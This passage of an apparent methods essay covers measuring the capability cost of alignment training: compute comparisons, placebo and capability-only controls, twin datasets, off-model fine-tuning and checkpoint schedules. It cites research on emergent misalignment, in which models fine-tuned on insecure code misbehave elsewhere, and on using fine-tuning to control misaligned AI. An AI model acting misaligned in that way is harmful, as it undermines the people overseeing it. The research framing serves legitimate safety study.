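A 32-billion-parameter model has a total loss of about 2.0 with either set of constants, so doubling the text lowers the loss by 1.4% or 0.9%, and adding 1% more text lowers it by about 0.02%. If the baseline gains 3 points per doubling, it gains a full point only when alignment uses more than a quarter as much compute as pretraining.

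These are order-of-magnitude figures. Hoffmann and colleagues' models had at most about 16 billion parameters and trained on at most 500 billion tokens, so a trillion is an extrapolation. The formula also describes uninterrupted runs, not restarts. The constants depend on the data too. Shen and colleagues trained small models on records of chess games and found β ≈ 0.68, so extra chess data reduced the loss much faster than extra text would.

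### How much compute post-training takes

InstructGPT is the best-documented early example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of supervised fine-tuning and 60 of reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Post-training therefore used about 1.8% as much compute as pretraining. Davidson and colleagues give 0.31%, but OpenAI's own figures are the better guide.

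At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days correspond to about 300 billion tokens and InstructGPT's 64.9 to about 5.3 billion. Both versions of the Chinchilla formula predict that another 5.3 billion tokens would have lowered GPT-3's loss by about 0.001, so a continued-pretraining baseline would have been almost the same model as GPT-3. Some of InstructGPT's compute also went into ordinary pretraining, because Ouyang and colleagues mixed updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning to reduce the drop in benchmark performance.

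Current ratios are harder to find because companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. Tice and colleagues still used a recipe close to the old pattern, with SFT on about 4 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the 550 billion used in pretraining.

Commercial reasoning models are probably very different. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of improvement from post-training alone. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing blog post by Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more compute for reinforcement learning on its model Composer 1.5 than for pretraining the base model. If that second-hand report is right, the ratio was above 100%, and the last row of the table applies.

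These ratios cover all of post-training, and most of this reinforcement learning presumably taught coding and reasoning. To estimate the tax from alignment alone, an experimenter should count only the compute used for alignment data and rewards, which could still be tiny.

### A study that added alignment data to pretraining

Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI systems in the pretraining data affects how a model behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens. They also had other language models write roughly 11 billion tokens of articles, stories and other documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The AI behaves well in about half of the documents and badly in the rest.

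They added the documents about well-behaved AI in three ways:

- **Throughout training:** 5 billion extra tokens in pretraining and 0.5 billion in midtraining.
- **Midtraining only:** about 0.5 billion extra tokens.
- **Continued pretraining:** 1 billion extra tokens after midtraining, half of them synthetic documents and half text repeated from midtraining.

All the models then went through the same post-training, SFT followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of responses. To measure alignment, Tice and colleagues described situations to the models and had them choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one. Before post-training, on the questions that the synthetic documents covered, the baseline chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with synthetic data throughout training chose it 9% of the time. After post-training, the three versions averaged 2 to 4 percentage points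 below the baseline across seven capability benchmarks, a gap that Tice and colleagues call a minimal safety tax.

All three versions trained on more text than the baseline, which stopped at 550 billion tokens. The main text describes no baseline that received a billion extra tokens of ordinary text, but this can hardly have affected the result. By the Chinchilla formula, another billion tokens would have lowered the loss by less than 0.0001, and another 5.5 billion by about 0.0005. At 3 points per doubling of training tokens, scores would have risen by 0.01 and 0.04 points, compared with a measured drop of 2 to 4 points.

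Counting the compute used to write the documents makes little difference either. Suppose a 32-billion-parameter model, the size of some that Tice and colleagues used, wrote all 5.5 billion tokens about well-behaved AI. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this would have taken as much compute as pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter model on 8.5 billion tokens. Adding the 5.5 billion tokens of training on the documents would bring the total to the equivalent of 14 billion tokens, about 2.5% of pretraining, which would be worth about 0.1 points.

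A baseline trained on a billion ordinary tokens would still have been useful, because it would have shown how much the benchmark scores change when a finished model resumes training on partly repeated text. Tice and colleagues did train a version with the same amount of continued pretraining, but on documents about badly behaved AI. Its benchmark scores could have helped to measure this change, but their table of capability results doesn't include them.

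The baseline's pretraining checkpoint came from an earlier data-filtering project by O'Brien and colleagues (2025). The versions with synthetic data added only in midtraining or afterwards share that checkpoint. The version with synthetic data throughout does not, and its training documents were in a different order. Tice and colleagues think the reordering may have affected its scores. They could not repeat runs with other seeds because each run took about 20,000 processor-hours.

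### Keeping the total number of tokens equal

An experiment that changes pretraining can avoid training an extra baseline by replacing text instead of adding it. If 5.5 billion synthetic tokens had replaced 5.5 billion ordinary ones, both models would have trained on 550 billion tokens, and the ordinary model would have served as the continued-pretraining baseline.

Tice and colleagues did this in another arm, where they removed documents that discuss AI. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and they replaced it with repeats of documents that had passed. The filtered model still trained on 500 billion tokens, but only 453.5 billion were unique, so it got less information from the same compute. The difference is small. Even if the repeats taught the model nothing, the Chinchilla formula predicts a loss only about 0.005 higher.

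The text that replaces the filtered data can also make the tax negative, as it did for Shilov and colleagues' filtered models. That gain is a real part of filtering's effect at a fixed compute budget. A developer who would train on less text after filtering should instead compare models trained with different amounts of compute.

### The objection that nobody would deploy a text predictor

Continuing to pretrain a chatbot's base model produces another text predictor, which few customers want. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, human raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and about 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included solved examples. Matching InstructGPT's fine-tuning compute would have meant 1.8% more pretraining for GPT-3, which wouldn't have made it competitive with InstructGPT. This baseline is therefore as poor a control for the alignment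 tax as the original pretrained model.

The objection applies only if the experimenter tests the baseline straight after pretraining. The better design continues pretraining the baseline with the amount of compute in the alignment ledger, then gives it the capability-only version of the post-training pipeline. The two models then differ only in the alignment training and the extra pretraining. The capability training doesn't belong in the ledger because both models receive it.

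The benefit of extra pretraining also depends on post-training. Shen and colleagues found that models with longer pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher after the same amount of it. They saw this in chess models and in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. A test before post-training can therefore understate the benefit of the extra pretraining.

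The raw baseline is still the right one for pretraining interventions, such as the synthetic documents, when the experimenter tests all the models before post-training.

More pretraining may also not be the best alternative use of the compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that reasoning training has offered gains comparable to those from more pretraining for a tiny fraction of the cost. If so, a developer who skipped alignment would put the compute into reasoning training, and the continued-pretraining baseline would understate what developers give up by using that compute for alignment.

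Shen and colleagues' experiments suggest that the best way to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning depends on the total budget. For each budget, they looked for the split that solved the most chess puzzles on the first attempt. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. When the model had 16 attempts at each puzzle, more pretraining was often the better use of compute. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical study, also finds that the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget at first, but then falls. An experimenter with a large alignment budget should therefore also train a capability-only control that spends the alignment compute on more task training, and report the tax against either this control or the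 continued-pretraining baseline, whichever is stronger.

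## Fine-tuning controls without alignment content

For a short alignment run like DirectRefusal, extra pretraining would hardly change the baseline, so the measured loss must come from fine-tuning itself, the alignment content or chance. An experimenter can separate the first two causes by training a capability-only control on ordinary task data and a placebo control on harmless data that resembles the alignment data.

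### Three taxes from four scores

In an invented example, a branch checkpoint scores 60 on a set of benchmarks, and an experimenter trains three models from it. The capability-only control scores 66, the placebo control 55 and the aligned model 54. The alignment tax is then 6 points measured against the branch checkpoint, 12 against the capability-only control and 1 against the placebo control.

| Control | Score | Tax | Question |
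|---|---|---|---|
| Branch checkpoint | 60 | 6 | How much worse is the model than before alignment? |
| Capability-only control | 66 | 12 | How much capability did the developer give up by training on alignment data instead of task data? |
| Placebo control | 55 | 1 | How much capability did the alignment content itself remove? |

The placebo is the most useful control for a researcher who wants to reduce the tax. Here, five of the six lost points come from fine-tuning on data like the placebo's, so rewriting the data or training more gently could recover far more than teaching the model to refuse less.

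The 12-point tax is the developer's real loss only if alignment training replaces task training. A ten-minute safety run doesn't, because the developer can do both. If a model scores 61 after task training followed by alignment training, its tax against the capability-only control is 5 points. For short alignment runs, the experimenter should therefore give both arms the same task training.

### Building the capability-only control

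Post-training often mixes alignment data with task data. If a pipeline has 90,000 task examples and 10,000 safety examples, the experimenter can build the control by either replacing the safety examples with 10,000 more task examples or leaving them out. Replacing them keeps the number of training steps the same, but the tax then includes the benefit of the extra task data. Leaving them out measures the effect of adding safety data to task training that would have happened anyway, but the control run is shorter. In both cases, the task data shouldn't closely resemble the benchmarks, or the control will score higher because it trained on similar questions.

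The control also needs good training settings. A learning rate chosen for teaching refusals may be a poor one for teaching maths, and a badly trained control makes the tax look too small. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the settings that give the best accuracy on a task with checkable answers. They study the reverse of a tax, the loss of safety when people fine-tune a model on harmless data, and argue that researchers in this field pick settings almost arbitrarily.

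One study fine-tuned four small chat models on five datasets with LoRA, which, like QLoRA, trains only a small set of added parameters. It tried four LoRA settings for each combination of model and dataset and tested the models after each of five epochs. Safety generally got worse in the first and second epochs and then improved, so a researcher who stopped early could conclude that fine-tuning damages safety when a longer and more accurate run would have shown little damage.

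The experimenter should try as many settings for a capability-only control as for the aligned arm, and should choose them using questions that are separate from the final test.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also ran a comparison that amounts to a capability-only control. SafeLoRA is a method for preserving safety during fine-tuning. It takes the changes that LoRA made to a model and adjusts some of them to fit the direction in which the model's original alignment training moved its parameters. Plain LoRA on the same task data is the natural control. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B on Science10k, a set of science questions:

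| Model | Accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.13 | 9.39 |
| Plain LoRA | 55.40 | 10.76 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 47.40 | 8.27 |
| SafeLoRA, safest checkpoint | 46.33 | 5.98 |

Compared with the model before fine-tuning, the safest SafeLoRA model has a tax of −20.20 points, meaning its accuracy rose. Compared with plain LoRA, its tax is 9.07 points. Part of that 9.07-point gap comes from checkpoint selection, because the researchers chose the plain LoRA model for its accuracy on the questions they report and the safest SafeLoRA model for its low rate of harmful answers. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint is a fairer match for plain LoRA, and its tax is 8.00 points.

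The tax also depends on the model. When Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint scored 5.31 points higher than plain LoRA and gave fewer harmful answers.

### What a placebo has to match

A placebo should have the same training settings as the aligned arm, even if other settings would raise the placebo's score. It is meant to reproduce the side effects of the alignment run, and tuning its settings separately would remove some of those effects.

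| Property | What a mismatch does |
|---|---|
| Number of examples, batch size and epochs | One model receives more parameter updates than the other |
| Total tokens | One model trains on more text and uses more compute |
| Learning rate, optimizer and the set of trained parameters | One run changes the model more than the other |
| Answer length | One model learns to answer more briefly |
| Reasoning format | One model learns to skip or restructure its chain of thought |
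| Author of the data | One model learns an unfamiliar way of writing |
| Subject matter | One model gets practice on the benchmark's topic |

An easy way to match length is to pair each alignment example with a harmless one that has about the same number of tokens in its chain of thought and about the same number in its answer. This also matches the spread of lengths, which can differ even when the averages are equal.

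Answer length can matter even when the training data is harmless. Two of the datasets that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used have answers of a single letter or word, and models trained on them gave similarly short and mostly incoherent answers to safety questions. The most accurate Qwen3-4B checkpoint from one of these datasets had a harmful-answer rate of 48.74%, up from 27.01% before fine-tuning. The models looked less safe because they had lost some of their ability to write answers, and the automatic judge labelled many one-letter answers as unsafe. DirectRefusal also consists of very short texts, so a model fine-tuned on it might lose some ability for the same reason.

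Researchers often match only some of these properties. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) tests whether training on reasoning data makes chat models less safe. The main training set has 10,000 examples written by a reasoning model, with a mean length of 2,408 tokens. The control has the same number of examples, but they come from MetaMathQA, a set of maths questions, and lack the tags that mark off the reasoning. The paper acknowledges that the control also doesn't isolate response length or mathematical content. If the two models behave differently, any of these differences could be the cause.

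### Twin datasets

A tighter design keeps the prompts and changes only the answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated prompts. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets, twelve of which have a counterpart with the same prompts but good answers.

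They also measured capability, as the average change on three tests of school science, school maths and instruction following. Models trained on bad answers lost 1.36 percentage points on average, while models trained on the controls gained 0.14, so the bad content lowered capability by about 1.50 points relative to the controls. This is an effect of misalignment, not alignment, but a placebo allows the same calculation for an alignment tax. They left out a test when its subject overlapped with that of the dataset. One dataset of wrong maths answers lowered the school maths score by 22.6 points, which is weak evidence of a change in the model's general ability.

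The thirteenth dataset, insecure code, shows the value of matching prompts. Its control is secure code, and the two share less than 5% of their prompts. On a scale from 0 (no change in misalignment) to 1 (the worst possible result), one model reached 0.275 after training on this control, while no other control moved any model above 0.090. Domingues and colleagues suggest that part of the shift may come from fine-tuning on code in general.

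The paper's main text describes each pair of twins as sharing a random seed, but an appendix lists the seed as one of the differences between them. Each combination has only one run, so the averages over many models and datasets are more reliable than any single comparison.

A twin dataset, which pairs the same prompts with different answers, is harder to make for safety training than for alignment training on harmless prompts. Safety prompts are harmful, so the alternative answers would have to come from a model that complies with at least some of them. An experimenter could use the branch checkpoint's own earlier answers, which teach the model nothing new, but they would differ from the safety data in authorship as well as content. With harmless prompts, the twin is also closer to a placebo. For honesty training, for instance, the same outside model could write both a candid answer and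 an ordinary one to each question.

### What happens when another model wrote the data

A model's capability after fine-tuning can depend a great deal on which model wrote the training data. In 2026, researchers who hope to use off-model SFT (fine-tuning on text that another model wrote) to control misaligned AI systems tested why it often makes models less capable. For several pairs of models, they used LoRA to train one model (the student) on the other's (the teacher's) answers to Alpaca, a dataset of general chat requests. The data had no alignment content, so each student was in effect a placebo control.

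They then gave each student 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Scores on IFEval and MMLU mostly held up. On MATH-500 and a set of Olympiad problems, the drop ranged from small to large depending on the pair of models. Scores fell more on the harder MATH-500 problems. MMLU needs only one output token, while the maths problems need long chains of reasoning, so the damage seems to be mainly to extended reasoning.

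A sample of 200 questions can reveal a large loss but not a small one. For scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 5 points if their errors are independent, and somewhat less when both answer the same questions. Performance on MMLU and IFEval could therefore have dropped by several points even though the measured scores were stable, and many published estimates of the alignment tax are no larger than that.

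The experimenters tested four explanations for the losses.

One possible explanation for the loss of ability was that the student imitates a weak teacher. If so, strong teachers should do no harm, but Qwen students also lost ability after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models. A regression of the loss on the gap in performance between teacher and student still predicted a substantial loss where the gap was zero. The loss and the gap were correlated, but mostly because of the Llama models, which are weak at maths and tended to harm the students that learned from them. Without the Llama models, the correlation was 0.389.

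The unpredictability of the text, measured by perplexity, also explained little of the damage to the student. Lists of three-digit numbers written by a teacher were less predictable to the student than chat answers were, yet they did much less damage.

The third explanation was that the training adds something like random noise to the parameters, which should harm the student everywhere. To test this, the experimenters trained students on an even mix of their own answers, labeled "mode A" in the system prompt, and a teacher's answers, labeled "mode B". The students lost ability only in mode B. When all parameters were trained instead of using LoRA, the Qwen students still showed this split, but Llama-70B lost ability in both modes. The teacher was a smaller Llama model, so Llama-70B may have had trouble telling its own answers from the teacher's.

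The explanation that they favour is that the student picks up the teacher's style of reasoning, which it is bad at using. They give five pieces of evidence and regard each as weak on its own:

- A small amount of training on chat answers that the student had written before it met the teacher's data usually restored most of its performance, although none of those answers concerned the benchmarks.
- When the experimenters began a damaged Qwen model's answer with text from the original Qwen model, its performance recovered much faster than that of Llama models with the same help.
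- The lists of numbers, which involve no prose reasoning, did much less damage.
- Two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of thought trained on answers without one. They lost less when the experimenters turned the chain of thought back on for the test.
- Adding ten of the teacher's answers to the prompt during training, and removing them for the test, protected Qwen-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1. It did less for Llama-70B and Qwen-4B. Ten answers from a model other than the teacher never helped.

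The experimenters consider the recovery after on-model training their strongest evidence. It shows that the ability was still there, since a few generic chat answers can't teach Olympiad maths. It is weaker evidence that reasoning style caused the drop, because training a model on its own earlier answers pulls all its behaviour back towards the original. The lists of numbers and the models with two modes test that cause more specifically.

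In one side experiment, models wrote chat answers in the voice of a pirate and were then trained on those answers without the instruction to talk like one. Only the score on IFEval, which directly penalises some stylistic quirks, fell noticeably. An odd voice is therefore not enough to damage a model's reasoning. Perhaps the steps of the argument matter more than the wording, since the steps remain the model's own when it talks like a pirate.

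The experimenters let Qwen-30B write up to 64 answers to each Olympiad problem, before and after training on Llama-8B's answers, and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct. The trained version solved fewer problems, and the gap narrowed but didn't close as the number of answers grew. Reinforcement learning on Olympiad problems also narrowed the gap, though not consistently.

These results suggest adding a short step to any tax experiment. After testing the aligned model, the experimenter trains it briefly on harmless chat answers that the branch checkpoint wrote, then measures capability and safety again. If capability returns and the model still refuses harmful requests, most of the tax was a side effect of the data's style. The second safety measurement is essential because the extra training might undo the alignment.

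### Separating the author from the content

Fine-tuning may do less damage when a model writes its own training data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a test of whether new content or the process of fine-tuning makes models less safe. The researchers fine-tuned a model on its own answers to questions from two harmless datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. The model then gave far fewer harmful responses than after fine-tuning on human-written answers to the same questions. The researchers concluded that the newness of the content or format matters more than the mechanics of fine-tuning. They measured harmfulness, so the result may not apply to capability.

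Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, give a mathematical reason to expect that self-written data changes a model less. Let p be the distribution of answers that a model gives to a certain prompt, and suppose a safety filter accepts a share α of them. Call the distribution of the accepted answers p⁺. Now take any set of training answers that all pass the filter, with distribution r. Then

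KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term on the right is the same for every safe dataset. It is large if the model rarely gives a safe answer and zero if the model always does. The second term depends on who wrote the data, and it is zero only if the training answers follow the same distribution as the model's own safe answers.

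If the filter accepts 40% of a model's answers to a harmful prompt, the first term is −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92. On a harmless prompt where the filter accepts 99%, it is about 0.01, so almost all of the divergence comes from the author. Lee and colleagues show that on harmless prompts, the average score of the accepted answers can differ from the model's usual average by at most 1 − α, or one point here. These results describe the training data, and a model can still lose ability when it learns from them.

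ThinkSafe has the model write its own safety data. It adds an instruction to each harmful prompt saying that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. It then keeps the answers that a safety filter accepts, along with the model's own answers to harmless prompts. The prompts come from the SafeChain dataset, so ThinkSafe can be compared with fine-tuning on SafeChain's original answers, which a larger model wrote. The table gives the results for two sizes of Qwen3. Reasoning is the average accuracy on four benchmarks. The safety failure rate averages three rates of harmful answers and the rate of refusing harmless questions.

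| Model | Training | Reasoning (%) | Tax against branch checkpoint | Safety failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 44.95 | | 48.22 |
| | SafeChain | 39.86 | 5.09 | 45.27 |
| | ThinkSafe | 43.97 | 0.98 | 29.65 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 64.87 | | 35.27 |
| | SafeChain | 60.93 | 3.94 | 37.58 |
| | ThinkSafe | 64.39 | 0.48 | 17.38 |

ThinkSafe had a smaller tax and made the models safer, so weaker alignment can't explain the difference. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the answers, because the added instruction and the filtering may also have changed what the models learned from them. The advantage might also shrink as models grow, since the tax from SafeChain was only 0.54 points on Qwen3-4B.

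Self-written text is a poor placebo for alignment data that came from elsewhere. It would probably do less damage than the alignment data, and the experimenter would blame the difference on the alignment content. A placebo should have the same author as the alignment data. To measure both effects, the experimenter can train four models, as in this invented example with a branch checkpoint that scores 60:

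| Author | Harmless content | Safety content |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | 55 | 54 |
| The model itself | 59 | 58 |

Comparing the columns gives a tax of 1 point for the safety content, and comparing the rows gives a loss of 4 points from the other model's writing. In other cases the effects might interact, so that safety data from another model does more harm than the two effects added together. The four scores would show that too.

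Xie and colleagues trained the two models in the safety column, one on the original safety data and one on the same data rewritten by s1.1-7B. They kept the original text when s1.1-7B's rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it. The rewritten datasets may therefore contain some text that s1.1-7B didn't write, in which case the experiment would understate the effect of authorship. Adding harmless datasets, both original and rewritten by s1.1-7B, would complete the design.

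### A placebo for the DirectRefusal result

Training on the DirectRefusal data that Huang and colleagues used also teaches a model to think for only one short sentence, so the placebo data needs harmless questions with equally short reasoning. The experimenter would take 1,000 everyday questions and give each the same chain of thought, such as "I can answer this question directly", followed by a reply about as long as a typical refusal. The rest of the training recipe would stay the same, including the learning rate, which starts at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and falls over the run.

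The questions should be easy enough to answer correctly in a sentence or two, so that the model doesn't learn wrong answers, and should not involve maths or graduate-level science. The replies should come from the same source as the refusals if possible, or at least from something other than s1.1-32B.

If the placebo lowered the average reasoning score of s1.1-32B from 63.40 to about 32, as DirectRefusal did, almost all of the published tax would come from teaching a reasoning model not to reason. If the score stayed near 63, refusal itself would be the likely cause. Counting how often each model writes its fixed sentence when it answers a benchmark question would also help, since a model that has learned to skip its reasoning would do so on maths problems too.

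SafeChain needs a different placebo because a larger reasoning model wrote its long chains of thought. The placebo would be harmless questions with answers of similar length from the same model.

The GPQA results that Huang and colleagues got with SafeChain are indirect evidence on style:

| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after | Tax | Fall in harmful answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59 | 51.52 | 7.07 | 29.60 |
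| DeepSeek32B | 55.56 | 54.55 | 1.01 | 8.60 |
| LIMO32B | 49.49 | 41.41 | 8.08 | −1.00 |

DeepSeek32B learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and a model from the same family generated SafeChain. Huang and colleagues conjecture that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model already produces. The off-model experiments fit this conjecture, as does the much larger loss of 15.16 points when DeepSeek32B was trained on DirectRefusal, whose one-line reasoning looks nothing like the model's own.

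Other explanations fit too. DeepSeek32B became only slightly safer after SafeChain, so its small tax may partly reflect weak alignment, as Huang and colleagues point out. LIMO32B weakens that explanation somewhat, because it didn't become safer at all and still had the largest tax. The taxes of 1.01 and 7.07 points are also losses of only 2 and 14 questions out of the 198 in this version of GPQA, each from a single training run. A much better test would be to train all three models on a harmless placebo in SafeChain's style with no safety content. If style is the cause, the placebo should hurt s1.1-32B and LIMO32B more than DeepSeek32B.

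### Preference training and reinforcement learning

The same two controls work for DPO. A capability-only control uses preference pairs from ordinary tasks, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to the same maths problem. A placebo requires pairs in which the preference is unrelated to alignment.

Choosing the preferred response at random seems the obvious way to make a neutral pair, but it makes a weak placebo. If π(y) is the probability that the model gives to response y, the first DPO update moves the parameters in the direction

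∇log π(preferred response) − ∇log π(rejected response)

Swapping the labels in a pair reverses the direction of the update, so with random labels the updates cancel on average. The model can then only memorise individual pairs, whereas real alignment data moves it consistently in one direction.

A better placebo has a consistent but harmless preference, such as always preferring the response that uses British spelling. It should match the alignment data in the number of pairs, the source of the responses and the typical difference in length between preferred and rejected responses. If the preferred responses in the alignment data are usually shorter, DPO will teach the model to be brief, so the placebo should teach brevity too.

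In reinforcement learning, the capability-only control is a run with a task-only reward. Suppose the aligned arm maximises

total reward = task reward + w × alignment reward

where w sets the weight of the alignment reward. The control sets w to zero and keeps the algorithm, the number of steps and the length limit on answers. Harmful prompts have no task reward, so the experimenter replaces them with more task prompts. If the alignment reward came from a reward model, dropping it also saves compute, which the control can use for extra training if the experimenter is matching compute and not steps.

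A reinforcement learning control needs a neutral reward that the model can learn to earn. A constant reward won't work. GRPO, for example, compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above their average, so the model learns nothing if they all get the same reward. Random rewards add only noise. The experimenter could instead reward a harmless habit, such as ending each answer with a set phrase.

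The placebo habit should be about as hard to learn as the alignment behaviour. If the branch checkpoint already refuses 40% of harmful prompts, a habit it shows in about 40% of its answers is a fair choice. The experimenter can then compare how quickly the reward rises in the two runs. Reinforcement learning mostly avoids the off-model problem because the model trains on its own answers. The placebo would mainly pick up other side effects, such as answers getting shorter or more uniform as the reward rises.

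## Comparing models at several checkpoints

Even with the right controls, an experimenter has to decide when in training to compare the models. Huang and colleagues, for example, tested s1.1-32B before alignment and after the fifth epoch. Capability can fall, recover or briefly rise in between, so the tax at the end of a run may differ greatly from the tax halfway through, or even have the opposite sign.

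### How a tax changes during training

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked the capability of OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, through its alignment training. They first fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, then aligned it in ten rounds of rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the response to each prompt that a reward model scored highest.

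As the reward rose, scores on French-to-English translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so an early test of common sense alone would have shown a negative tax. Lin and colleagues plot these changes but give no table of the drops, so their evidence is better for judging the direction of the changes than the size.

They measured every drop from the model that had already gone through SFT on ShareGPT, so their tax leaves out any ability lost during SFT. InstructGPT's results show how much this choice can matter. On SQuADv2, a reading comprehension test, the largest GPT-3 scored 64.30 without solved examples in the prompt. In the same test, Ouyang and colleagues measured 57.67 for their SFT model and 59.85 for InstructGPT. InstructGPT's tax is 4.45 points against GPT-3 and −2.18 points against the SFT model. (The SFT model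 is only roughly InstructGPT's branch checkpoint. It trained for 16 epochs, while the reinforcement learning started from a version that had trained for two, with some pretraining text mixed in.)

The length of the training run can also change whether the measured tax is positive or negative. Ouyang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT for 512,000 episodes instead of the usual 256,000, using three seeds. In each episode, the model answers one prompt and receives one reward. On SQuADv2 and DROP, another reading comprehension test, the model started out better than GPT-3 and finished slightly worse.

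Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, reports a numerical trajectory for eight seeds. Yuan took a Qwen3.5-4B model already trained with SFT on questions about companies' financial filings and trained it with DPO on 549 response pairs. In 378 pairs, the preferred response was a detailed analysis and the rejected one was a shortened version without the figures and dates. In the other 171, both responses called a software tool, but the rejected one called the wrong tool. Yuan used LoRA on 8 of the model's 32 layers and added a retention term to the loss, which rewards the model for keeping the preferred responses probable.

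The alignment measure was the preference margin:

m = 0.5 × (change for the preferred response − change for the rejected response)

Each "change" is how much the response's average log-probability per token has risen since the branch checkpoint. Yuan saved each model at step 20, at the steps where m first passed 1, 3 and 5, and at step 180, when training ended. The three capability tests had 160 questions each. In the router task, the model must sort a query into one of five categories. In the tool-call task, it must write a correctly formatted request to a tool, and in the extraction task, it must pick out a company, a section and a date from a passage.

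The table gives averages over the eight seeds, with all taxes measured against the branch checkpoint.

| Training step | Margin | Router accuracy (%) | Router tax | Tool-call tax | Extraction tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 93.75 | | | |
| 20 | 0.75 | 85.2 | 8.6 | 6.9 | −1.3 |
| 24–30 | 1.09 | 81.6 | 12.2 | 4.8 | −2.0 |
| 84–98 | 3.12 | 58.7 | 35.1 | 9.7 | −1.3 |
| 112–138 | 5.13 | 62.6 | 31.2 | 5.8 | −0.4 |
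| 180 | 6.73 | 63.6 | 30.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The tool-call tax was lowest at the end of training, when it was about a third of its peak. The extraction tax was negative, meaning performance had improved, until the end, when it became a loss of half a point, small enough to pass Yuan's equivalence test. Reporting only the final checkpoint, step 180, would make the tool-call task look more stable than it was and hide the early gain on extraction.

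The router task's partial recovery is also misleading, because the model got better at following the format while it got worse at sorting queries. The model can fail by inventing a category or by choosing the wrong one of the five real categories. Invented categories made up 0.7% of answers at a margin of about 1, 19.6% at about 3 and 10.6% at the end. Wrong choices rose throughout, from 14.8% at step 20 to 25.8% at step 180.

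The seeds differed much more at the end than at the beginning. Router accuracy ranged from 82.5% to 87.5% at step 20 and from 48.8% to 76.9% at step 180, where the tax was between 16.9 and 45.0 points. The order of the seeds also changed, and the run with the highest accuracy at a margin of 5 was sixth of eight at the end.

Yuan trained no placebo or capability-only control, so these taxes include the effects of fine-tuning on any data. Yuan notes that some of the early loss may come from starting at the full learning rate instead of building up to it. The preferences concern the quality of financial answers, so the results may not carry over to safety training.

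### Fixing the schedule in advance

Yuan's schedule combines two useful kinds of checkpoint. Checkpoints at fixed steps show the effect of a given amount of training and can be used with any control. Checkpoints at fixed levels of the alignment measure show the tax for a given amount of alignment, even if runs align at different speeds. The experimenter should choose both kinds before training starts and name one checkpoint as the main result, as Yuan did with step 180, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one later.

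The spacing matters because capability often changes fastest early in a run. Yuan's largest drop on the router task came between steps 30 and 84, where there were no checkpoints, so the lowest point could lie anywhere between margins of 1 and 5. Checkpoints at steps 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160, doubling each time, would put more of them early without adding many tests. If testing takes a lot of compute, the experimenter can run a few small benchmarks at every checkpoint and the whole benchmark portfolio at two or three. Storage is rarely a problem with LoRA, which only requires saving the small set of added parameters.

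Saving a checkpoint when the alignment measure crosses a threshold requires a reliable measurement. Yuan averaged the margin over the last 20 training pairs, or about two and a half training steps. An average over so few pairs is noisy and can cross the threshold by chance before the model's true margin does. Measuring alignment every few steps on a larger set of held-out prompts would reduce this problem.

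The experimenter should also measure every arm in the same way, including using the same number format for the parameters. Yuan trained and tested the models with their original parameters compressed to 4 bits each. Loading the same fine-tuned models at 16 bits cut the average margin on the training pairs from 7.12 to 2.95. Comparing one arm's margin at 4 bits with another's at 16 bits would therefore be invalid.

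### Plotting capability against alignment

With several checkpoints, the experimenter can draw a curve for each alignment method, with the alignment measure on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. The curves help most when methods work at different speeds. Here are two invented methods, each tested at three checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Method A: safe responses (%) | Method A: capability | Method B: safe responses (%) | Method B: capability |
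|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60 | 66 | 40 | 67 |
| Middle | 90 | 62 | 70 | 65 |
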